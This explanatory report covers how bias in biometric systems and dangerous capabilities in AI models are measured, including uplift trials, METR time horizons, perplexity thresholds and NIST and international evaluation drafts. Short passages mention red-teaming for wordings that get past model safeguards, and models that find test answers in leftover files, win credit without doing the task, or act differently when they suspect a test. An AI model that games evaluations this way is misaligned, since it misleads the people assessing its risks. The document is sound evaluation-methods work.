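NIST has a preferred summary measure but has not committed to it. Its current web table, last updated in March 2025, gives five summaries, including the ratio of the worst rate to the best, the ratio of the worst rate to the geometric mean, and the Gini coefficient. For false matches, NIST takes the best and worst rates from 50 groups, formed from five regions of birth, five age ranges and two sexes. Singal described demographic disparities as persistent in an account of the 2026 one-to-one results.

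### What ISO/IEC 19795-10 requires

The biometrics subcommittee, SC 37, began work on an international standard for these tests in 2020. Its first four working drafts drew 47, 68, 101 and 93 comments. National bodies approved the text unanimously, according to Biometric Update's *International standard for biometric bias measurement unanimously approved*, and it appeared in October 2024 as ISO/IEC 19795-10. John Howard and Yevgeniy Sirotin, who helped develop GARBE, edited the standard.

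ISO (2024) requires testers to write a plan before they begin. The plan must name the groups, the error rates, the measures of difference and the size of difference the test is meant to detect. It must also explain how the testers will determine who belongs to which group and how many people they need. A supplier who follows these rules can't pick the most flattering measure after seeing the results.

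The tester chooses the groups. The standard discusses sex, age, height, weight, skin lightness, ethnicity, gender and language, and testers may use more than two categories for sex. Testers must establish sex from DNA or by asking the person. They should not infer anyone's group from the photograph under test, because a distorted image could then affect both the label and the match. Many existing collections fit these rules poorly. For example, police officers assigned the demographic labels in NIST's mugshots.

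The standard doesn't prescribe a single fairness figure, as Öztürk and colleagues point out. For two groups, it offers the difference and the ratio between their error rates. For more than two, it offers the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the geometric mean, which NIST favoured, and the Gini coefficient, which Howard and colleagues favoured. ISO had ended the argument over function points the same way, by accepting rival methods. Measures that combine several differences into one, such as GARBE, appear only in an annex that sets no requirements, and Vemury and Howard had called them "deprecated" in 2022. A revision of the standard began in January 2025, three months after publication, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI 19795-10*.

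### Whether the standard should set a limit

The standard does not specify how much difference is acceptable. It leaves that to regulators and buyers, and suggests that they express any limit in one of its measures.

The best argument for leaving the limit out is that the harm depends on the use. Grother and colleagues observed that a high FNMR inconveniences an honest person at a gate but helps a person who applies for a second passport under a false name, so one limit could hardly suit both cases. Measurement experts also have no special authority over how much unequal risk a society should accept, just as they have none over where to set the drink-driving limit. There was probably a practical reason as well, since national bodies from countries with different discrimination laws would have found it much harder to agree unanimously on a limit.

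A supplier can follow every rule in the standard, report a hundredfold difference between groups and still advertise a test "according to ISO/IEC 19795-10". Many buyers will not know what to ask for. They also cannot copy an existing limit, because in 2019 the tolerable difference had "never been formally specified" for any use of biometrics, according to Grother and colleagues. Without a common limit, researchers set their own. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) defined "inequitable" by a statistical criterion based only on false negatives, so a product with very unequal false matches could pass.

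A universal limit would have been a mistake, but the standard could have included example limits for a few common uses, such as border gates and phone locks, for regulators to adopt or change. These would need to cover accuracy as well as equality, as Schuckers suggested, since system D would pass any limit on differences alone. They would also have to name the measure, because A and B would both fail if a regulator allowed a factor of 10 between the worst and best groups, but B would pass if the same factor were applied to the geometric mean.

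## What tests of dangerous AI capabilities measure

NIST could correct its fingerprint labels because every pair of prints either came from the same source or didn't. People who test AI systems for danger can also mark most answers right or wrong. But they want to know whether someone could use the system to cause severe harm, and they have no collection of known cases to check against. So they measure something easier, such as the share of chemistry questions the system answers correctly, and use the result to argue how dangerous it is.

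### Four kinds of test

The cheapest kind of test is a fixed set of questions. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, released one called DualChem in October 2026, the first from its partnership with CAISSI, the NIST centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions are realistic, with answers that could serve a good or a bad purpose, rather than openly harmful requests. Scale keeps them private because models learn the answers to tests that circulate widely.

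Scale ran about 30 models on DualChem. They typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67 percent. Models usually answered a question even when they identified a possible harmful use. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

Scale's research lead said the team wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get from a model. No novices took the test, though, so the 67 percent describes the model's answers, not what anyone could do with them. FedScoop explains "uplift" as help beyond what the person already knows, whereas an uplift trial compares the AI system with other tools, such as web search. In FedScoop's sense, even an encyclopedia would give a lot of uplift to someone who knows no chemistry.

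In agent tasks, the model does a job instead of answering a question. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives a model a computer, tools and a goal, and lets it work through many steps in a simulated environment. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a program can check the results. Each model normally gets six independent attempts at each task.

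Experts can also probe a system freely, which developers call red-teaming. A virologist or security specialist plays the attacker, changes tactics as the system responds, and reports which attacks worked. They may, for example, look for a wording that gets past all of a model's safeguards. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends red-teaming for finding new risks, which testers can then measure more systematically. Red-teaming results are hard to compare, because a system that looks safer may just have faced a less skilful expert.

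In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system and compare how well the two groups do. These trials are the slowest kind of test, but they come closest to measuring how much an AI system would help someone cause harm.

### One test, two boxes

The Forum's brief classifies tests by method (benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled trials) and by objective. The objectives are to measure a model's maximal capability before developers add safeguards, what remains possible with the safeguards in place, and uplift.

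These categories overlap. The Forum's scheme treats an uplift study as an objective, but the brief says researchers typically run uplift studies as controlled trials and often use controlled trials for uplift studies. The brief's summary table leaves out uplift studies and compares only maximal-capability and safeguard tests, which is understandable because an uplift trial can be either type. It measures what the model could contribute to an attack if the safeguards are off, and what a member of the public could get from the model if they are on.

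DualChem also fits two categories. It is a benchmark by method, but the percentage of correct answers measures capability, while the model's readiness to answer risky questions measures safeguards. A model that refuses half the questions and answers the rest perfectly would look weak on capability and only partly safe. Anyone who reports a single DualChem score therefore has to explain how they marked refusals.

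Tests sorted under the same subject can still measure different things. The Forum's examples of biological evaluations include a test of how well safeguards keep a model from giving information useful for creating new pathogens. Another example is a laboratory trial in which people attempt steps in synthesising a pathogen, to compare how well they do with a model and with only web search.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

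*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest uplift trial of this kind, run in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. All of them received four hours of training in using AI models and were then randomly assigned to one of two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

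Participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had five tasks, which together model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence:

1. measuring small volumes of liquid accurately with a pipette;
2. keeping human cells alive and growing;
3. assembling two rings of DNA from fragments;
4. using cells to produce a virus, for which the researchers chose a type common in gene therapy;
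5. measuring the amount of RNA in a sample.

The researchers told participants the goal of each task but not the method, and left them to find the right materials in an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing tasks 2 to 4. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) did so. The difference is not significant, but with only nine successes in total, the trial had little chance of detecting one. The 95 percent range for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. Before the trial, the researchers had assumed success rates of 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. At the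 much lower actual rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results lean towards a modest benefit. In cell culture, 69 percent of participants succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, by pooling all the tasks in a statistical model they chose after seeing the data. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. It did no better at assembling DNA, where the AI models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

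The trial is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it is poor evidence about the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case, and point out that newer specialised systems make far fewer errors in analysing sequences, which participants had trouble with. Participants had access to GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model in the trial, only in the last two weeks. But better answers from a model may not help novices learn to keep a dish of cells free of contamination, so uplift may not have grown as fast as benchmark scores, and measuring it would require running the trial again.

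### From a score to a harm

A developer who argues that a model is dangerous, or safe, because of its test results relies on a chain of inferences. Each link needs its own evidence:

| Link | What has to be true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Items | the questions or tasks represent the wider class of interest | statistical methods exist, but testers rarely have a random sample |
| Elicitation | the testers brought out the model's best performance | comparisons between set-ups, which give only a lower limit |
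| Score | the marking rewarded real success | automatic and manual checks |
| Capability | the model does as well on untested, less tidy work | some, mostly showing a drop |
| Human baseline | the model adds to what people can do without it | one large laboratory trial and some small ones |
| Threat pathway | the step tested is one that holds attackers back | mainly expert judgement |
| Harm | people would try, succeed and cause damage on a large scale | no direct test |

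Elicitation means the prompting, tools and tuning that testers use to get the best out of a model. It can have a modest but real effect on scores. When METR (2026) switched to different software for running its tests, it compared five models on the same tasks under both systems. The estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Most of the differences were within the noise, but task by task, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better on the old system. Testers who find a better set-up learn that the earlier score was too low, but they can't show that no better one exists, which matters if a determined attacker has months to look for it.

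Marking can go wrong when a model gets credit without doing the task. METR uses AI models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which people then review. Marking is fairly reliable, at least where success is clear-cut.

The link between test scores and capability is weaker. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when graders judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check. The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that top its index of AI capabilities (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

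Experiments don't cover the later stages. The laboratory trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it tested each task separately, so it can't show that someone who passes every task could carry out a whole project. It also didn't measure how many people would try. Experts have to estimate what the trial left out, and their estimates can be badly wrong. For example, specialists and experienced forecasters expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the others to complete the main sequence.

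Tests of dangerous AI capabilities face the problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Landing-gear engineers have a similar problem because they can't determine the strength of steel from its hardness, but they can measure strength directly by loading the steel until it breaks. Nobody can directly test in this way whether an AI system would enable someone to make a biological weapon.

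### The questions in the test and the questions they stand for

Statisticians have worked out the items link best. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) sets out the statistics behind NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed questions, and generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider class of questions.

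The two have different uncertainties, because a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Let n be the number of questions and k the number of attempts at each. Let W be the average variance between attempts at the same question, and B the variance between questions in the model's chance of getting them right. For a simple average, the squared standard uncertainties are then

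benchmark accuracy: u² = W / (kn)

generalized accuracy: u² = (B + W / k) / n

Suppose a test has 200 questions. A model always gets 120 of them right, gets each of another 60 right half the time, and always fails the remaining 20. Its accuracy is 75 percent, W is 0.075 and B is 0.1125.

| Attempts per question | Uncertainty of benchmark accuracy | Uncertainty of generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
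| 1 | 1.9 points | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 0.6 points | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 0.2 points | 2.4 points |

With more attempts at each question, the score on these 200 questions can be measured as precisely as needed. But more attempts soon stop improving the estimate for the wider class of questions, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions and can only be reduced by adding more of them.

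Keller and colleagues tested their methods on results from 22 leading models on three common benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a model that beat another on the test may not do better on new questions. The report also recommends a statistical model that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. The statistical model gives narrower uncertainty ranges in many cases but requires more assumptions.

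On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the estimated difficulty of the questions for the 22 models was only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers had assigned. Either people and models find different questions hard, or the writers' labels are wrong. Either would be a reason to doubt a tester who labels a question "expert level" and concludes that a model that answers it has expert ability.

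An average score can also hide how a model fails. A group of models scored about 83 percent on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about small tables of data and one about logical fallacies. They tended to get each table question right every time or wrong every time, but were less consistent across attempts on the fallacy questions. An attacker who can ask again and recognise a correct answer would gain more from an inconsistent model than from a consistent one with the same score.

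All these calculations treat the questions as a sample from some larger class, but nobody has a list of that class for dual-use chemistry. With 600 questions, DualChem's best score has a standard uncertainty of about 2 points as an estimate of generalized accuracy, if the questions are a random sample. But experts picked the questions, so the sample isn't random, and the 2 points don't account for whatever the experts overlooked. Wayman and colleagues criticized confidence intervals for NIST's fingerprint collections for the same reason.

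### Time as a scale

Percentage scores from different tests can't be compared with each other. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt at a common scale. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it.

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, with about five years' experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another four, the task counts as two hours. METR then runs the model on all the tasks and fits a logistic curve for the chance of success:

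P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. Suppose h is 2 hours and β is 1. The model then has an 80 percent chance of succeeding on a half-hour task and a 20 percent chance on an eight-hour one. Its horizon therefore depends on how reliable it has to be, falling from 2 hours at 50 percent reliability to half an hour at 80 percent.

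The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models usually finish much faster than people. A model also doesn't necessarily succeed half the time at every task of the horizon's length. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, because models could already complete nearly all the old ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

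The human times are a weak point of METR's test. In the version released in January 2026, 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. By March the uncertainty had grown large. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent range from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

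*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how much errors in the human completion times matter. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. At the present pace, an error of a factor of 2.3 would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months, which is fairly reassuring for policy.

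The choice of tasks affects the scale too. Between METR's first task set and the one from January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR accepted that it was now estimating a slightly different quantity. The quantity changed with the tasks because METR had no fixed rule for which tasks belong in the set.

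Equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in difficulty for a machine either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. In Stevens's terms, minutes are a ratio scale for human time, but they may do little more than rank models by capability.

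The bigger limit is that nearly all the tasks are about software. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. For its November update, METR also tried tasks that need judgement, and its staff found that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at 80 percent success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times those OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times Google's. This is closer to the situation in biometrics, where a technology test and a test in use measure different things, than to the refutation Naam takes it for. But it does mean that "27 hours" can't be taken as the horizon for work in general, let alone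 for growing a virus. The scale is more promising for cyberattacks, which are software tasks with a clear outcome.

### Perplexity as a scale

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a measure that needs no tasks and no people. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by how well they predict text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came, then over N tokens

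loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. The loss is 0.92 and the perplexity is 2.5 (lower is better for both). A perplexity of 2.5 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among 2.5 tokens.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own computer code, which it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and says that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't claim to know which. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour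 well enough.

Loss is an attractive measure because it changes smoothly, doesn't run out of hard questions as a fixed test can, and falls before anyone knows which new abilities to test for. Pachocki thinks surprising abilities come mainly from better prediction. If that is right, a limit on loss would cover dangers that no existing question set includes.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Kaplan's main objection is that loss misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train the model by rewarding good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese account of the reply,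 lists Kaplan's examples, with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four models but comes third on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, so a limit on loss would have treated them as equal, but they scored 130, 133 and 140.

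Kaplan adds that developers can shift the number through how they train a model or format the test. If a limit applied only to pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Ivanov roughly estimates the size of this loophole in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen about 52 percent as fast as capability at the frontier. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. That would be a substantial effect for one number, and Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone.

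Comparing losses between companies is harder, partly because Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If a model predicts a 1,000-token passage with a loss of 0.99 per token, GPT-3.5's figure, its total loss is 990. If another company's software splits the same passage into 1,300 tokens, and its model predicts the passage equally well, the loss per token is 990 / 1,300, or 0.76. That figure would suggest a model that can solve open mathematical problems, even though the model is no better than GPT-3.5 at predicting the passage. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix this, but each company also tests on its own private code, and some code is easier to predict. Kaplan therefore compares only the slopes of the two companies' curves.

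Like Rockwell hardness, perplexity needs a full written procedure before two laboratories can compare results, and it doesn't have one yet. Even with a shared procedure, perplexity wouldn't settle whether a model is dangerous. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Perplexity looks useful as a warning that a model is about to become more capable in some way, but it can't replace a test of whether the model helps people make a weapon.

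### Thresholds with similar names

Developers define their biological thresholds by who gets help and with what, not in hours or in loss. The 2025 versions of three companies' safety frameworks each had a level for serious help to non-experts. Companies revise these documents often, so anyone comparing them has to name the version.

| | OpenAI, "High" (April 2025) | Anthropic, "CBRN-3" (May 2025) | Google DeepMind, "CBRN uplift level 1" (September 2025) |
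|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | novices with a basic relevant technical background | people or groups with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | actors with low to medium resources |
| Compared with what | tools available in 2021 | the threshold names no baseline | the threshold names no baseline |
| What counts | creating a known biological or chemical threat | creating or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | additional expected harm on a severe scale |

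The Anthropic and Google DeepMind thresholds cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, some of which OpenAI's does not cover. More important for a tester, the three thresholds end at different points. OpenAI's ends once the novice has made the threat, while Anthropic's also includes its use. Google DeepMind's concerns expected harm, which depends on how many people try and how much damage each success would do.

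Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of making a known pathogen from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, but deploying the pathogen is hard for other reasons. An evaluator might reasonably say the model gives meaningful help with creating a threat, but not significant help with deploying a weapon. Whether the model adds severe expected harm would depend on how many people try, and evaluators can't learn by testing the model whether that number is ten or ten thousand.

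The baseline matters just as much. In the laboratory trial, the novices without AI had the internet of 2025, so their baseline was close to the 2021 tools in OpenAI's comparison. A company that compared its new model with AI models already on the market would find much less uplift, but could still report the result as "uplift". Two developers who both announce that a model is "below the threshold for biological uplift" may have measured different outcomes, for different people, against different baseline tools.

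## Who is writing common terms and methods for these tests

Developers could avoid such mismatches if they all used the same written definitions. Government institutes have begun to write some, starting with tests that use fixed sets of questions. NIST published its draft on uplift only in November 2026. All of these texts are voluntary. The US government has built a test of hacking ability but keeps the details secret. The European Union requires developers to evaluate their most advanced models but lets them choose the tests.

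### NIST's drafts on benchmarks and uplift

The centre at NIST first worked on misuse. While it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it drafted AI 800-1, guidelines for developers on managing the risk that people will deliberately use their models to cause harm. According to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), the public had until 15 March 2025 to comment on the second draft.

On 30 January 2026 the centre published a draft of AI 800-2, which covers a more technical subject, automated benchmarks for language models. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or evaluate AI systems. It has a glossary and three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST asked commenters which practices were already established, which were only emerging, and which terms the whole field should standardise,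 so the draft can't yet be describing a consensus.

NIST didn't plan to publish the comments. Outsiders may be able to obtain them through disclosure rules, but they can't easily find out what critics objected to or which objections NIST rejected. An ISO committee, by contrast, has to record sustained opposition in its minutes. Government institutes abroad were still citing the January draft in July.

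NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the uplift draft, SP 2400-801, on 24 November and gave the public 90 days to comment, compared with 60 for the benchmark draft. A common definition would help, because organisations use "uplift" differently. RAND, an American research institute, uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's institute has described uplift studies as a way to assess how bad actors might use AI.

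Organisations also choose different baselines. Suppose 5 percent of novices complete a laboratory task without help, 10 percent with web search, 14 percent with last year's AI model and 15 percent with the new one. The new model's uplift is then 10, 5 or 1 percentage points, depending on the comparison. A standard could allow different baselines for different purposes, but it would have to require organisations to state which one they used.

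Even the word "uplift" is a little misleading, because it implies improvement. In the laboratory trial with novices, the measured uplift on the main sequence of tasks was −1.4 points. Medical researchers call the same kind of quantity a treatment effect, which can be positive, negative or zero.

### The International Network's agreed points

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together institutes from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

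Members met in San Diego in December 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute, which coordinates the Network in 2026, published the results in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed that evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they run it, and choose between testing a model's best performance and its performance in ordinary use. Evaluators should also check the quality of their results even on a small budget, for example by reading transcripts, and take steps to make the results hold outside the test. Reports should describe each evaluation separately, in enough detail for others to repeat it, with headline findings that non-specialists can understand. Evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because a safeguard that works in one language may fail in another.

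Serious laboratories are unlikely to object to any of these points. They cover how to run and report any kind of test and don't mention any dangerous capability, so two institutes could follow them all and still mean different things by "biological uplift".

Much of the agreement also came from one member. NIST wrote in February 2026 that the preliminary consensus reflected many of its centre's efforts, including the draft of AI 800-2. The consensus and the draft are therefore not independent evidence that experts have converged on the same practices. This does not necessarily make the practices worse, since NIST also supplied much of the content of the biometric testing standard, although there it could draw on years of common tests.

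Another group, the Evals-consensus initiative, is trying to reach agreement without governments in charge. According to *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), it consults people from policy, research, industry and evaluation practice using the Delphi method, in which participants answer questions separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then may revise their own. The organisers registered their procedure in advance, which makes it harder for them to redefine consensus after seeing the answers.

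### Guidance for people who run the tests

The Network had finished its first guidance document by its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) is for third-party evaluators, who test models for businesses and governments. It covers only automated evaluations, in which software marks the answers, often with the help of another language model. It does not cover red-teaming, agent tasks, uplift trials, writing new tests or interpreting results.

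The Network chose automated evaluations because new evaluators will probably run them first. This order makes sense for training evaluators, but for dangerous capabilities it starts with the kind of test furthest from actual harm. Members plan to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes an exercise in which members have already tested some agents together.

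In its guidance on comparability, NAAIMES separates how a model produces its answers from how evaluators mark them. Evaluators should always mark every model's answers the same way, but they need not use the same prompts. Suppose two models score 60 and 50 percent with the same prompt, and 62 and 70 percent with the best prompt that testers can find for each, so that the ranking reverses. Someone worried about misuse should care more about the second comparison, because an attacker can also look for a prompt that works.

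Searching for the best prompt can inflate the score. Imagine a test with 100 questions and 20 prompts that are equally good, each giving the model an even chance on every question. The scores will scatter around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of the 20 will be about 59 percent on average, by luck alone. The Network therefore tells evaluators to divide their questions into separate sets:

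- an exploratory set of 2 to 5 questions, to see how the model behaves;
- a tuning set, typically 70 to 80 percent of the questions, for trying out prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set, typically 20 to 30 percent, which testers don't look at until the final run.

This removes the inflation but leaves fewer questions for the final score. If a test has 200 questions and testers reserve 50 for the final run, the standard uncertainty of a 75 percent score rises from about 3 percentage points to 6. That matters for tests of dangerous knowledge, because a specialist may have to write and check every question. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets typically matters more.

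Evaluators also have to state how they combine several attempts at one question. Take a model that has a 20 percent chance of answering each question correctly:

| How testers count a success | Expected score |
|---|---|
| average over all attempts | 20% |
| at least one correct answer in 10 attempts | 89% |
| at least three correct answers in 5 attempts | 6% |

All three are correct descriptions of the same model. The Network asks evaluators to choose the method that fits their purpose and to report it, along with the model's settings, the company that ran it and whether the safeguards were on. Two evaluators who do this may still get different scores, but a reader should be able to see why.

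Models can also spoil a test. Some find the answers online or in files left on the test computer. Others behave differently when a question suggests they are being evaluated. The Network asks evaluators to report any sign of this, and warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A block of steel has the same hardness whether or not it is in a testing machine, so metrologists have no equivalent problem.

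The guidance has a glossary, but it covers the mechanics of testing, such as "rubrics" and "sandboxing". Even these terms vary between close partners. The Network uses "capability elicitation" where NIST's draft uses "performance optimisation". The Network also calls one set of tasks an "evaluation", while others call it a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole activity. This causes less confusion than the terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" do in biometrics, but a buyer could still receive fewer tests than they thought they had ordered.

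### Questions the Network left open

Members disagreed on whether an evaluation needs a risk model, a theory of how the measured property could lead to real-world harm. UK AISI reported that risk models at their best tie evaluations to concrete scenarios instead of abstract capabilities. Participants replied that many evaluations, such as those on public benchmarks, don't measure risk.

The choice of taxonomy matters much more for dangerous capabilities than for general ones. Suppose one institute sorts its biology tests by subject and puts questions about assembling DNA under molecular biology. Another sorts them by the steps an attacker would have to take and puts the same questions under production. If attackers can already buy assembled DNA but can't keep cells alive, a high score on those questions matters little, and only the second scheme would show this. A taxonomy based on steps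 would be more useful to a government but harder to agree on, because experts dispute which steps hold attackers back.

The July guidance partly addresses this. When a benchmark is only indirectly related to what evaluators want to know, NAAIMES tells them to justify the connection with evidence, including threat models, but it doesn't supply any threat models itself.

Members have since published separate answers to other open questions. The French institute advises evaluators with little money to first find out what decision their work will inform, then start with light tests and run more thorough ones if they see a warning sign. This saves effort if the light tests rarely miss a dangerous model.

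The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that people use applications built on top of models, while much evaluation research has dealt only with the models. A model that often suggests wrong DNA sequences may do much better with software that checks them, so a dangerous-capability score for the model alone may not hold for the combination.

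*What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's institute and published by the country's industry department, ISED, recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default and report the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and any conflict of interest. But it recommends withholding techniques that defeat a model's safeguards and questions that explain how to make weapons. In those cases, evaluators can publish how they created and checked the questions, perhaps with invented examples.

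How much detail is shared would depend on who receives it. The public would get a general description of a test on pathogens, for instance, while other governments' institutes could receive sensitive parts under suitable controls. Developers may need the exact wording that got past their safeguards to fix the fault.

The Canadian institute also wants evaluators to keep a large part of each test set secret as a check. If a model scores 90 percent on the published questions but 70 percent on equally hard secret ones, it has probably seen the published ones before.

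UK AISI recorded no agreement on how much freedom a report template should allow. A strict template would make reports easier to compare, but Canada's institute warns that it could also encourage evaluators to game it.

### Drafts on their way to formal standards

NIST also writes what it calls zero drafts, early texts that standards committees can take up and develop. One covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST released an outline of it in 2025 and invited comments until 12 September to inform the first full draft. The agency plans an overarching framework to help people design tests for particular systems and to fit with present and future ISO/IEC standards.

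A ready-made text could save a committee many months of its 36-month limit. It would also let NIST strongly influence the structure before other countries have proposed anything. National bodies could still rewrite the text or vote it down.

A related draft, AI 200-2, was open for comment from 7 August to 6 October 2026. It proposes a "TEVV-Athlon", a four-stage method by which organisations build their own assessments instead of relying on one common test, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). This lets a hospital and a bank use the different tests they need, but it doesn't provide the common test a government needs to find out which of two models is more dangerous.

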